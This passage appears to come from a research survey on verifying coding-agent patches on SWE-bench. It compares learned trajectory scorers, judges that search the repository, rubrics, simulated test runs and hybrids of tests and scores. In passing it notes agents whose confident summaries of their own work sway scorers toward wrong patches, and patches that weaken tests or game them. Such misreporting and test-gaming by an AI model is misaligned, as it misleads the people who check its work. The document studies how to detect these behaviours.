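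A likely explanation is that this AUC pools trajectories from all 500 issues, so a scorer can get a high AUC by recognizing which issues are easy. Suppose an agent solves an easy issue in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten. A scorer that gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy issue and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one has an AUC of 90%, counting ties as half. But because all attempts at the same issue get the same score, its choice among them is no better than chance.

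Shum and colleagues also trained two smaller scorers that improved selection by similar amounts (4.7 and 4.5 points) but differed by 9.5 points in AUC. Only the scorer with the higher AUC worked as a training reward. A developer therefore needs to know how a scorer will be used before deciding which measure to trust.

### What the scorer relies on

A trajectory contains useful evidence about a patch. It may show that the agent ran the example from the issue and got the right output, or that the agent never found the relevant code. But it also contains the agent's opinion of its work, which may be wrong.

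Jain and colleagues trained versions of their scorer with parts of the input removed:

| Input | Verdicts correct | Issues resolved, best of 26 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The patch alone determines whether the issue is fixed, but removing the trajectory lowered selection performance by 5.2 points. Jain and colleagues conclude that the scorer relies heavily on clues other than the patch, especially the agent's thoughts. The table supports the reliance on other clues better than the emphasis on thoughts, because removing only the thoughts lowered performance by 1.4 points. Most of the trajectory's value for selection seems to come from the commands and their output, which can be legitimate evidence.

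The agent's remarks may still mislead the scorer. Jain and colleagues examined a wrong patch that the scorer had judged correct, written for a SymPy issue about mappings between groups. They looked for the passages that received the most attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) when the scorer answered YES. The top two were the agent's list of what it had done, which included reproducing the issue and handling edge cases, and its statement that the fix worked.

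High attention doesn't prove that these remarks caused the wrong verdict. Deleting or reversing the remarks and checking whether the score changes would be a more direct test. Still, the remarks could mislead the scorer, because a confident summary is weak evidence of a good fix if the agent also writes one after bad fixes.

### When the agent changes

A scorer that has learned patterns specific to one agent may fail on another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* with a newer OpenHands scorer, a 4-billion-parameter model trained mainly on people's real use of the agent.

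An agent's work in real use rarely comes with a test result, so Wang and colleagues used code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged change. They could measure this for only 4% of about 150,000 pieces of work, each running from a user's request to the agent's message that it had finished. To learn from the rest, they had OpenAI's o3 label each piece for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood intent or a frustrated user. The scorer learned to predict both these labels and code survival.

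They then used 148 SWE-bench Verified issues to compare three ways of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had each attempted every issue four times, with at least one success and one failure among the eight attempts. The results for a single model cover only the issues on which that model's own attempts had mixed results. The table shows how many percentage points each scorer gained or lost compared with choosing at random.

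| Training | Sonnet 4.5, best of 4 | Opus 4.5, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Gym trajectories only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Real use added, success only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Real use added, success and behaviour labels | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

Without the behaviour labels, the scorers helped with Sonnet but chose worse than chance with Opus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the labels to recognise signs of failure that apply to any agent, such as skipped tests or unfinished edits.

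The gain of 15.9 points is much larger than the gain on either model alone. If Opus solved more of these issues than Sonnet, a scorer could gain a lot by preferring Opus's style. In that case, a preference for Sonnet's style would also explain how the scorer trained only on SWE-Gym lost 12.3 points. The gains of 2.6 and 3.9 points are a better guide to how well the scorer compares attempts by the same agent.

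The method's accuracy also depends on how success is labelled. The best version counted a piece of work as successful only if all of its code survived. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the model to predict the exact share that survived, it chose among eight attempts as badly as the scorer trained only on SWE-Gym.

Predicting real outcomes was also difficult. The best version had an AUC of 69% for predicting code survival, while the version trained only on SWE-Gym scored 45%, slightly worse than guessing. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure, since users may delete correct code for other reasons.

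### Reasoning before the verdict

A YES/NO scorer gives no reasons, so a developer can't check how it reached a score. *SWE-World* (2026) criticizes this lack of explanation and adds that the method can be sensitive to long, noisy trajectories. Its own model receives the text of the unit tests and writes a simulated test report before giving a verdict. It can therefore replace a broken environment but not missing tests.

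Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write an analysis of a trajectory before judging it. They first had GPT-5.5 compare successful and failed attempts at the same issue and explain the difference, then trained the Qwen model on about 10,000 of these explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model then judged about 109,000 more trajectories, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the test result and −1 when it didn't.

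Accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the explanations and 78% after reinforcement learning. Always answering YES would also have scored 66%, because 66% of the test trajectories were successful. The original model answered NO for only 68 of 43,445 trajectories, and it scored below 66% because many of its responses contained no usable verdict.

The final model accepted 85% of the successful trajectories and rejected 64% of the failed ones. Its accuracy was 82% on SWE-smith but only 62% on R2E-Gym, where always answering YES would have scored 68%. These tests were fairly favourable to the model, because the same agent produced the training and test trajectories, and Hu and Chong separated the two sets by issue rather than by repository.

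### Judging four patches together

Xu and colleagues' model, R4P, also generates reasoning before its verdict, but it receives no trajectory. They argue that scorers trained on trajectories depend too much on one agent's way of working. R4P takes the issue and four candidate patches, compares the patches, and lists the ones it predicts are correct.

Comparing patches can reveal errors that are hard to notice in one patch alone. For example, if one patch reads a dictionary entry directly and another supplies a default, the difference draws attention to the case where the entry is missing. Patches that edit different places also show the model more of the code.

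Xu and colleagues built R4P from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write six patches for each SWE-Gym issue and combined these into 7,599 groups of four. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the share of correct verdicts in each group as the reward, so three right out of four earned 0.75. Training a model to judge one patch at a time was unstable and improved it little.

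R4P was tested on 1,340 patches that four agents had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. Almost exactly half were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The general-purpose models in the table also judged four patches at a time.

| Model | Verdicts correct | Groups with all four correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 34.6% |
| R4P | 72.2% | 41.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 71.5% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.4% | 25.7% |
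| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, untrained | 61.9% | 18.5% |

The untrained Qwen model was right 55.9% of the time when it judged patches one by one. Comparing four patches at once added 6 points, and training added another 10. R4P roughly matched the best general models of its time, although it was built on a much weaker one. Current general models would probably do better.

R4P's mistakes cluster within certain groups of patches. All four verdicts were right in 41.8% of groups, compared with the 27% expected if each verdict had an independent 72.2% chance of being right. Majority voting over repeated runs would correct few errors, because when Xu and colleagues sampled R4P's verdicts 32 times, all 32 agreed for 88.8% of the patches.

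Xu and colleagues used R4P to choose among 16 patches from Mini-SE, a small agent they had trained with R4P's verdicts. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 26.2% to 32.8%. R4P was more accurate on longer patches and on groups whose patches were very similar or very different, where its accuracy approached 90%.

R4P has no access to the rest of the repository, so it can miss a conflict between a patch and code that none of the four candidates touches. Xu and colleagues examined the general models' errors and blamed this kind of missing context. They decided against letting R4P search the repository because judging a patch could then become as hard and slow as writing one.

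## Is a judge more accurate when it can search the repository?

One patch for the web framework Django shortens a year to two digits with the expression `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`. With Python's built-in `format`, this correctly turns the year 476 into "76". But the file that the patch changes has its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the patched code crashes. The patch doesn't show that function, so a judge has to look through the file to discover the problem.

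The learned scorers described so far take the issue, the patch and often the trajectory as input, but they can't search the repository. Their input may not show whether the failing case ever calls the changed function, or whether other code relies on the function's old behaviour. A judge with repository access can open files to check, still without running the project's tests. So far, searching alone has brought modest gains, of less than five percentage points in the experiments that come closest to changing only the judge's access to the repository.

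### The same judge with and without search

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), the source of the Django example, tests how much searching the repository helps a judge. The test used 200 patches that one agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified issues, half of them correct. The judge saw each patch alongside the reference patch and had to decide whether the two would get the same test results. The table shows how often it was right.

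| What the judge could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer at once from the issue and patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Answer at once, with the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Search the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Search, and fill in a structured argument | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Searching the repository made Sonnet slightly more accurate. Opus was no more accurate with search than with the text of the changed files, and its two scores differed by one patch.

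The structured argument made a larger difference. The judge had to write down what each patch changes, trace the code each test runs, predict whether the test passes under each patch, and name any test whose result differs between the patches. This took about twice as many steps as an ordinary search. The gain of six or seven points suggests that judges with repository access often don't use it well. In the Django case, a judge with ordinary instructions assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, while one that had to trace the call searched for the definition and found the crash.

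Ugare and Chandra also examined Opus's remaining errors. Sometimes it still assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, or guessed an outside library's behaviour from its function names. In other cases it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that no test would detect it.

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mature company codebases. A judge that searched the repository on its own agreed with a panel of experts on 78.0% of 750 points. Agreement was 95.2% for a system that gave the judge a precise statement of what to accept, selected the relevant code, and combined checklist answers by a fixed rule.

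The searching judge's 93% accuracy depends on access to both the reference patch and the developers' fail-to-pass tests, so the result applies to repositories where suitable tests exist but won't run. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the judge can read the tests but not the reference patch. It also uses only repositories newer than the models, to rule out memorized fixes.

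### How Dockerless judges a patch

Dockerless, the system by Zeng and colleagues, needs no tests, but it does need the reference patch. It organizes the search around a few questions:

1. A model reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions. They ask where the fix should take effect, what the code should do, which tests would confirm it, or what else might break.
2. A separate search agent takes each question and explores the repository with read-only commands such as `find` and `grep`. The agents work in parallel, and each returns an answer with file names, line numbers and extracts of code.
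3. The model reads the issue, both patches and the collected answers, and gives a verdict of 1 for a correct patch or 0 for a wrong one.
4. The system turns the probabilities of 1 and 0 into a score, just as earlier scorers do with YES and NO.

In one example, the patches change how the plotting library Matplotlib sets the colour of a label. The reference patch introduced a helper variable, while the candidate put the same logic into a single line. The candidate passed the tests, but the DeepSWE scorer gave it 0.035. Dockerless gave it 0.996 after gathering evidence on how the code for the horizontal and vertical axes sets the colour.

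According to the published prompts, neither the model that writes the questions nor the search agents see the candidate patch. The search therefore shows what a correct fix has to do, and the judge considers what this candidate does only in the final step. The same answers could serve every candidate for an issue, but the judge could easily miss an unexpected flaw, such as the call to Django's own `format`, unless one of the questions happened to lead to the right code.

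To train Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5, work through all the steps on patches with known test results. They kept an example only if its final verdict matched the test results. They also dropped searches of fewer than 4 or more than 30 turns, and allowed at most four wrong patches for each correct one. They used the remaining examples, from about 3,700 issues, to train a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the questions, search and judge.

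Keeping only the examples whose verdict matches the test results removes many bad examples, but it is a weak check on the reasoning because, with only two possible verdicts, flawed reasoning will often lead to the right one.

Dockerless needs a reference patch, so it can't judge a patch for an open issue. It suits merged commits that have no tests or can't be built, which are plentiful in project histories and could supply training tasks. Nobody has to set up the environment first, but scoring a patch took about three minutes when Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless during training. That is longer than the roughly 50 seconds Xu and colleagues measured for running an issue's tests.

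### Where the lead comes from

Zeng and colleagues tested Dockerless on 500 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. Half the patches in each set were correct. The table shows each judge's AUC.

| Judge | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dockerless | 81.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 75.9% | 59.5% |
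| GLM-5, untrained | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, untrained | 70.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, untrained | 69.4% | 58.5% |
| DeepSWE scorer | 66.7% | 62.9% |
| R2E-Gym scorer | 64.3% | 55.1% |
| SWE-Gym scorer | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| OpenHands scorer | 48.6% | 52.2% |

The four general models were not trained for the task, but they were also given the reference patch, so they are the fairer comparison. They could not search the repository, and they had to output 0 or 1, while Dockerless gives a graded score. If half the patches are correct, the AUC of 0-or-1 verdicts equals their accuracy, because two patches with the same verdict count as a tie. Graded scores usually have a higher AUC because they also rank patches that would get the same verdict. If the general models' figures come from their 0-or-1 verdicts, graded scores might have narrowed the gap with Dockerless.

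The four trained scorers were designed to work without a reference patch, and Zeng and colleagues don't specify whether they gave them one. If they didn't, Dockerless had a large advantage. The comparison also leaves out SWE-RM, the strongest of the earlier scorers. Its published AUC isn't comparable because it was measured on different trajectories.

The best evidence on searching comes from varying the number of questions. With no questions, and so no search, Dockerless still had an AUC of 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified. The AUC rose to 81.0% with four questions, but was 79.6% with six and 80.3% with eight. Zeng and colleagues suggest that extra questions bring in redundant or noisy evidence, though differences of about a point on 500 trajectories could also be chance.

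Search therefore accounts for about 2.7 points of the 14.3-point lead over the DeepSWE scorer. The rest must come from other differences, such as the reference patch, the training data and the newer base model. Even the 2.7 points may be too high, since Dockerless was trained to judge with collected answers, and a model trained to judge without them might have done better. Zeng and colleagues did not test Dockerless without the reference patch, so the patch's contribution is unknown. They also varied the number of questions only on Python issues. Searching could matter more on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, where Dockerless leads the best general model by 8.2 points, but that lead could also come from its training data, which included issues in other languages.

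### Writing criteria before seeing the patches

A judge of fixes for an open issue must work without a reference patch. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) have an agent explore the repository and write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good patch should meet. Another model then grades each candidate patch against the rubric.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the rubric, with up to 30 turns to read the code. Its criteria fall into four groups, which cover whether the patch changes the right places and little else, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating (for example by weakening tests), and whether the code should behave properly when it runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the issue, the rubric and the final patch, and marks each criterion as met or not. The score is

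S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. If a rubric has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a patch meets all but the second, its score is 4/6, or 0.67.

Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose among 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue. They compared rubrics with four other methods. The table shows the share of issues resolved with patches from two Qwen models.

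| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other candidates | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Score from GPT-5, which sees only the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

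Rubrics achieved more than half of the possible gain for both models. They resolved 35 more issues than generated tests for Qwen3-32B and 26 more for Qwen3-Coder. One likely reason is that few generated tests distinguish between the candidate patches, whereas a rubric written by Sonnet 4.5 has more than 20 criteria on average and allows partial credit. Rubrics were also cheaper, at about $0.29 per issue for 16 patches, compared with $0.52 for tests. However, Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a leading model, and newer models write better tests.

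GPT-5, reading only the issue and the patch, judged fixes more accurately than either the generated tests or the comparison with a generated patch, even though Sonnet had explored the repository for both. The benefit of searching the repository depends on the quality of what the model produces from it.

To isolate the effect of searching, Raghavendra and colleagues also had Sonnet write rubrics from the issue alone, without access to the repository. The share of issues resolved fell by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. For an issue about keyboard markup in a documentation tool, the rubric written without access specified only a change to the file that generates the HTML. The rubric written with access specified the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`, which is much easier for a grader to check.

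The choice of grader mattered little, with results for Qwen3-Coder ranging from 52.6% with GPT-5-mini to 55.0% with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting. The model that wrote the rubric mattered more. The best three writers reached about 54%, while Qwen3-32B reached about 43%, only a few points above random choice. Part of that gap arose because Qwen3-32B produced a readable rubric for only 74.6% of issues, and every patch without one scored 0.

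All these experiments used SWE-bench Verified's working environments, where the agent that wrote the rubrics could run commands. Grading doesn't need an environment, but the rubrics may be somewhat worse for a repository that can't be built.

### Criteria that a correct patch can fail

Sonnet's rubrics had an AUC of 88.6% on the Qwen3-32B patches, higher than Dockerless's 81.0%. Sonnet's result may partly reflect how easy each issue was, as may the SWE-Gym scorer's high AUC on Qwen3-Coder-Flash.

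Sonnet's rubrics are strict enough that the developers' own fixes, which all pass the official tests, scored only 0.82 on average. The most common problem was with criteria about where to make changes, which could require a location the developers had not chosen.

Raghavendra and colleagues gave GPT-5 the reference patches and official tests for 100 issues and had it classify the rubric criteria as useful or unhelpful. When the rubric and the tests agreed about a patch, GPT-5 classed 22% of the judgements as unhelpful. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, it classed 46% of the failed criteria as unhelpful. These criteria demanded one particular solution, repeated another criterion, or contradicted the issue or the reference patch.

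The other 54% pointed to plausible faults that the tests had missed, most often an untreated root cause or a neglected edge case. A Matplotlib issue illustrates this kind of fault. Saving a figure crashed if it contained an inset, a small plot inside a larger one. The candidate patch avoided the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero. It passed the official tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when it worked out the layout. The rubric caught this fault because it required the inset to keep its size and position.

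The same rubric also had weaker criteria. Two of them required the patch to set a specific attribute before calling a specific method, so a patch that prevented the crash in another way would lose points twice.

These percentages depend on GPT-5's opinion of what is useful, and GPT-5 had also graded the patches. Human reviewers might have judged usefulness differently. An unhelpful criterion that every patch fails does little harm when the scores are used to choose among candidates. It does more harm when a developer accepts only patches above a fixed score, since even the merged fixes lose almost a fifth of the points.

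### Simulating the tests

*SWE-World* simulates test reports, which are meant for repositories that have tests but no working environment. The system gives its judge the relevant code, the text of the tests, the candidate patch, the reference patch and another model's short analysis of the bug. The judge doesn't search the repository itself. It reasons through what would happen if the tests ran, and returns 1 only if it predicts that all of them would pass.

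SWE-World trained the judge on the results of real test runs and on examples of reasoning written by a larger model. The larger model saw the true result of each run and wrote an argument leading to it, as if it didn't know the answer. In an experiment with 4,000 training examples, the judge's accuracy was 71.2% when trained with this reasoning and 57.8% without it.

The final 32-billion-parameter version matched real runs on 75.4% of held-out trajectories, and a 72-billion-parameter version matched 77.0%. The larger version passed 80.7% of the correct patches, and 78.0% of the patches it passed were correct. These figures imply that it also passed about 27% of the incorrect ones. GLM-4.7, a general model with a suitable prompt and no special training, matched real runs 76.8% of the time. Specialized training therefore gave a smaller model similar accuracy, but did not improve much on a good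 general model.

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) used SWE-World to choose among eight patches from their own coding agent. SWE-World simulated the tests three times for each patch, and they chose the patch with the highest average. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 61.4% to 70.8%; a perfect choice would have given 76.2%. The simulation agreed with real runs on 71.6% of trajectories. (The paper's running text gives 77.6%, but it appears to swap accuracy with precision, the share of passed patches that are correct.) A judge that is wrong more than a quarter of the time can still choose well, because it only has to rank one correct patch above the wrong ones.

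This gain would be hard to repeat on an open issue, because Song and colleagues list the tests among the simulation's inputs, and *SWE-World*'s prompt also includes the reference patch. *SWE-World* had the same advantage over the older scorers it was compared with, which were built to judge without the reference patch or the official tests. Choosing among eight patches, it resolved 68.2% of issues, compared with 59.4% for the R2E-Gym scorer and 59.6% for an OpenHands scorer.

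SWE-World has a second model that simulates the output of commands an agent runs while it works, such as a script that reproduces the bug. Errors in this output can mislead the agent before it submits a patch. When the larger version of this model replaced real execution, the share of issues that the agent MiniMax-M2.1 resolved fell from 68.4% to 60.2%. Zeng and colleagues found a similar loss, 7.1 points on average, when four other models worked on three benchmarks in a bare Linux system without the projects' dependencies. The models and benchmarks differ, but simulated output may be little better for an agent than having no prepared environment.

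## Does combining tests with a learned score beat either alone?

In April 2025, a hybrid verifier that combined generated tests with a learned score resolved 51.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The tests alone resolved 43.7%, and the score alone 42.8%. This comparison, which Jain and colleagues made for R2E-Gym, is still the most detailed evidence that the two work better together. There is much less evidence from stronger agents.

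Tests and learned scores fail in different ways. Generated tests often leave candidates tied, but an agent's confident summary can't affect their results. Learned scores rarely tie, but the agent's presentation of its work can sway them. If tests first eliminate most of the wrong patches, the scorer has fewer persuasively presented wrong patches to overrate.

### How R2E-Gym combines them

R2E-Gym's testing agent writes ten tests at a time. Jain and colleagues trained it on 2,203 trajectories of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tests, and did little to filter out the unsuccessful ones. The agent also receives a sample test file from Django to show the expected format, which improved the tests for about 2% of issues.

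The hybrid chooses among an agent's patches in four steps:

1. The learned scorer rates every patch, and the system keeps only the *n* highest-scoring ones.
2. The system runs the project's regression tests on these patches and finds the best result.
3. Each patch that matches the best result gets one point for every generated test it passes. The others get no points.
4. The system adds each patch's points to its learned score and chooses the highest total.

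The cut-off has to come before the regression tests. Otherwise, a patch outside the top *n* might have the best regression result, and every remaining patch would get no points for its tests.

Suppose four patches have equal regression results:

| Patch | Learned score | Generated tests passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.91 | 7 | 7.91 |
| B | 0.88 | 9 | 9.88 |
| C | 0.80 | 9 | 9.80 |
| D | 0.35 | 10 | 10.35 |

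If *n* is 3, the system drops D and chooses B, which ties with C on the tests but has a higher learned score. Without the cut-off, it chooses D.

The cut-off helps if D is wrong and passed its extra test only because that test is faulty, but it hurts if D is correct and scored low because its trajectory was long or untidy.

Apart from the cut-off, the learned score does little more than break ties. The score can't exceed 1, so a patch that passes nine tests and scores 0.05 beats one that passes eight and scores 0.95. That gives a single test a lot of weight, considering how many generated tests are faulty.

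A calibrated score would allow a more balanced combination. Claude Opus 5's tests accepted 66.8% of correct patches and at most 14.1% of wrong ones on SWEPatchTest, so a correct patch is at least 4.7 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Suppose a patch has a learned score of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1 that it is correct. Passing the tests would multiply these odds by 4.7 and raise the probability to about 88%. Failing them would lower it to about 37%. This calculation assumes that the tests and the scorer make independent mistakes. If both rest on the same misreading of the issue, a pass raises the probability much less.

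### What each part contributes

Jain and colleagues compared tests, a learned scorer and a hybrid of the two on the same 26 patches per issue. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of issues, and always choosing a correct patch when there was one would have resolved 64.4%, so better selection could add at most 30 percentage points. The tests alone added 9.3 points, the scorer alone 8.4, and the hybrid 16.6. The hybrid's gain is almost the sum of the other two, which suggests that the tests and the scorer mostly helped on different issues.

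Jain and colleagues then changed or removed parts of the hybrid:

| How the patch was chosen | Issues resolved |
|---|---:|
| Learned score alone | 42.8% |
| Learned score and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Hybrid, with tests from Agentless | 48.8% |
| Hybrid without the cut-off | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |

More than half of the improvement over the learned score came from the project's own regression tests. The generated tests added another 3.6 points, or 18 issues. Repositories without usable tests can't supply the larger part of the gain. Generated tests might recover some of it by catching patches that break old behaviour, but the experiment did not include a hybrid without regression tests.

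Replacing Agentless's tests with those from a specialized testing agent resolved 11 more issues. Agentless prompts a model for tests without training it for the task or letting it explore the repository. Training probably explains some of the gain, but the testing agent could also read existing tests and run its own.

The cut-off added only six solved issues, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Jain and colleagues suggest that the cut-off limits the harm from toxic tests, which pass a wrong patch and fail a correct one.

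### More tests or more patches

Extra computing time can be used to generate more patches or more tests. In one configuration with 16 patches per issue, the hybrid resolved 47.6% of issues. Five more patches raised this to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3%. According to Jain and colleagues, running the testing agent also usually takes much less computing time than running the coding agent.

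The two options differ by only four or five issues, but adding tests should help more than adding patches at this point, because each new test provides evidence about all 16 patches. A new patch helps only if it is correct and the system would otherwise have chosen a wrong one, and it may itself be a wrong patch that scores well. However, more tests can't help if none of the 16 patches is correct.

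### DeepSWE and rubrics

The DeepSWE agent was also tested with this method. According to Together AI, its success rate rose from 42.2% with a single attempt to 57.9% with 8 candidates and 59.0% with 16, so the first eight produced most of the gain. Tests alone and a learned score alone each added more than 10 points. Combining them therefore added less than 7 points over the better of the two, similar to the 7.3 points in R2E-Gym.

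DeepSWE's result shows that the method still worked on an agent that started eight points higher. It is not an independent replication, because Jain and Singh also trained DeepSWE's verifiers and the agent was trained on R2E-Gym's tasks.

Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics as a different kind of score. They found that adding up the evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests and rubrics can work better than using either alone. A rubric's partial credit can separate patches that tie on the tests, and the rubric's grader never sees the agent's remarks about its own work.

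The experiment is a brief addition to the main study, and the paper presents it as a starting point for further work. Using both methods would cost about $0.81 per issue for 16 patches, compared with $0.29 for rubrics alone. The tests and rubrics may also share mistakes, since the same model wrote both.

### The same verifiers on stronger agents

Shum and colleagues tested DeepSWE's two verifiers separately, but not the hybrid, on three agents, with 32 candidates per issue for each agent. Both verifiers helped the stronger agents much less. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved. The single-attempt figure for OpenHands-LM comes from Together AI, whose setup may have differed.

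| How the patch was chosen | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single attempt | 37.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless's tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE's tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE's scorer | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

DeepSWE's tests added about 7 points for the weakest agent, 3 for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and less than 1 for Qwen3-Coder-Max. The gains from its scorer shrank in the same order, and for Qwen3-Coder-Max, using the scorer was slightly worse than making a single attempt. A hybrid of the two might still have helped Qwen3-Coder-Max, since verifiers that are weak on their own can correct each other's mistakes, but both would have had little to contribute.

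SWE-RM still added 7.6 points for the strongest agent, so selection can help even when the agent is strong. The older verifiers were probably too weak to judge the newer agents' fixes. DeepSWE's scorer has a lower limit on trajectory length than SWE-RM and was trained on far fewer repositories. DeepSWE's tests may also have been too simple to expose a strong agent's mistakes.

For these agents, replacing an older scorer with a better one helped more than an older hybrid of tests and scores plausibly could have. Whether adding tests would improve SWE-RM's choices is an open question. Shum and colleagues combined its scores with test results only as a reward for training an agent.

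Tests have improved too. *CWM* (2025), which describes an open coding model from Meta, reports that the model resolved 53.9% of issues in a single attempt and 65.8% when it wrote 40 tests per issue to help choose a patch. Choosing the most common patch, without any tests, resolved 58.4%. The 11.9-point gain over a single attempt is larger than the gain from R2E-Gym's tests on a weaker agent. If tests are this useful, a learned score may have less to add, although it could still break ties.

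### Should the gain shrink as agents improve?

On a fixed benchmark, the gain should eventually shrink as agents get stronger, because fewer issues will have a mix of correct and wrong candidate patches. The choice of patch matters only on those issues. The table's last column shows the share of the possible gain that each method achieved. For the two groups of different agents, the single-attempt figure is the group average.

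| Candidates and method | Single attempt | After choosing | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R2E-Gym agent, 26 patches, hybrid | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| DeepSWE agent, 16 patches, hybrid | 42.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 58% |
| Three strong agents, 3 patches, model as judge | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Six strong systems, 6 patches, agreement | 77.6% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 69% |

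In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the three strong agents, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, each wrote one patch per issue, and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped choose among them. The chosen patches resolved only seven more issues than Claude Opus 4.5 alone, a gain of 1.4 points. Even a perfect choice would have added only 8.3 points to the average.

In R2E-Gym, combining the two verifiers gained 7.3 points over the tests alone, about a quarter of the 30 points available. The same fraction of 8.3 points would be about 2 points, or ten issues. This estimate is rough because the remaining errors of strong agents may be harder to detect. Generating more than three patches per issue would also raise the highest achievable score.

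Agreement between patches may also provide some of the evidence that a hybrid would otherwise add. In *A Single Patch Is Not Enough*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared patches from six systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Their method, PatchFusion, chooses without using tests or learned scores. It favours patches that change the same files and code as other candidates, then keeps edits that recur across the group and removes unsupported ones.

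PatchFusion resolved 426 issues, compared with 396 for the best single system and an average of 388 for random choice. It also beat the selectors based on tests and language models in the same comparison. The six systems use different models and agent frameworks, so their agreement is better evidence that a patch is correct than agreement among repeated attempts by one agent. But some may agree because their models memorized the same public fix. Coding agents usually run tests as they work, so test results had probably already shaped many of the patches.

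Unlike a hybrid that only chooses among complete patches, PatchFusion can combine parts of several, so it can sometimes resolve an issue that every candidate fails to fix. In one Django issue, the command that opens a database shell started it with no environment variables. A full fix required changes in two places. Three of the six candidate patches made the needed edit in one place and three made it in the other, so all six failed. PatchFusion combined the two edits into a patch that passed the official tests.

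*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that using learned verifiers to choose among 32 attempts raised scores by up to 7.9 points for the smaller models and 4.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. This fits the expectation that stronger agents benefit less. Scores were still well below what always choosing the best attempt would have achieved.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, found that choosing among several attempts helped their agent more as the agent improved. They trained it both to fix issues and to write tests that catch wrong fixes, then evaluated it on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues held out of training. Before training, the agent resolved 31.9% of the issues on its first attempt, and choosing among eight attempts raised this to only 33.5%. After training, it resolved 43.0% on its first attempt, and choosing among eight raised this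 to 50.5%.

Selection added 1.6 points before training and 7.5 points afterwards. The possible gain was slightly larger after training, because the share of issues with at least one correct attempt rose from 46.7% to 60.7%. But better selection explains most of the change, since the system achieved about 11% of the possible gain before training and about 42% afterwards. Mohsin and colleagues did not use a separate learned scorer, so their results don't show whether one would have added more.

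With a stronger agent, the evidence from generated tests and from a learned score may also overlap more. A scorer that takes the trajectory as input already has the results of the agent's own tests. If those include a good reproduction test, a generated test of the same behaviour adds little. A useful extra test would have to check something the agent overlooked, such as another input or another function affected by the same bug.

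The gain could remain large on harder issues and in unfamiliar projects, where even strong agents often fail and repeated attempts give different results. Those projects may also lack the regression tests that accounted for more than half of R2E-Gym's improvement over its scorer alone. The most useful experiment would compare tests, a modern scorer and a hybrid on the same patches from a current agent, with and without the project's regression tests.

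## Can a coding agent be trained on these verdicts?

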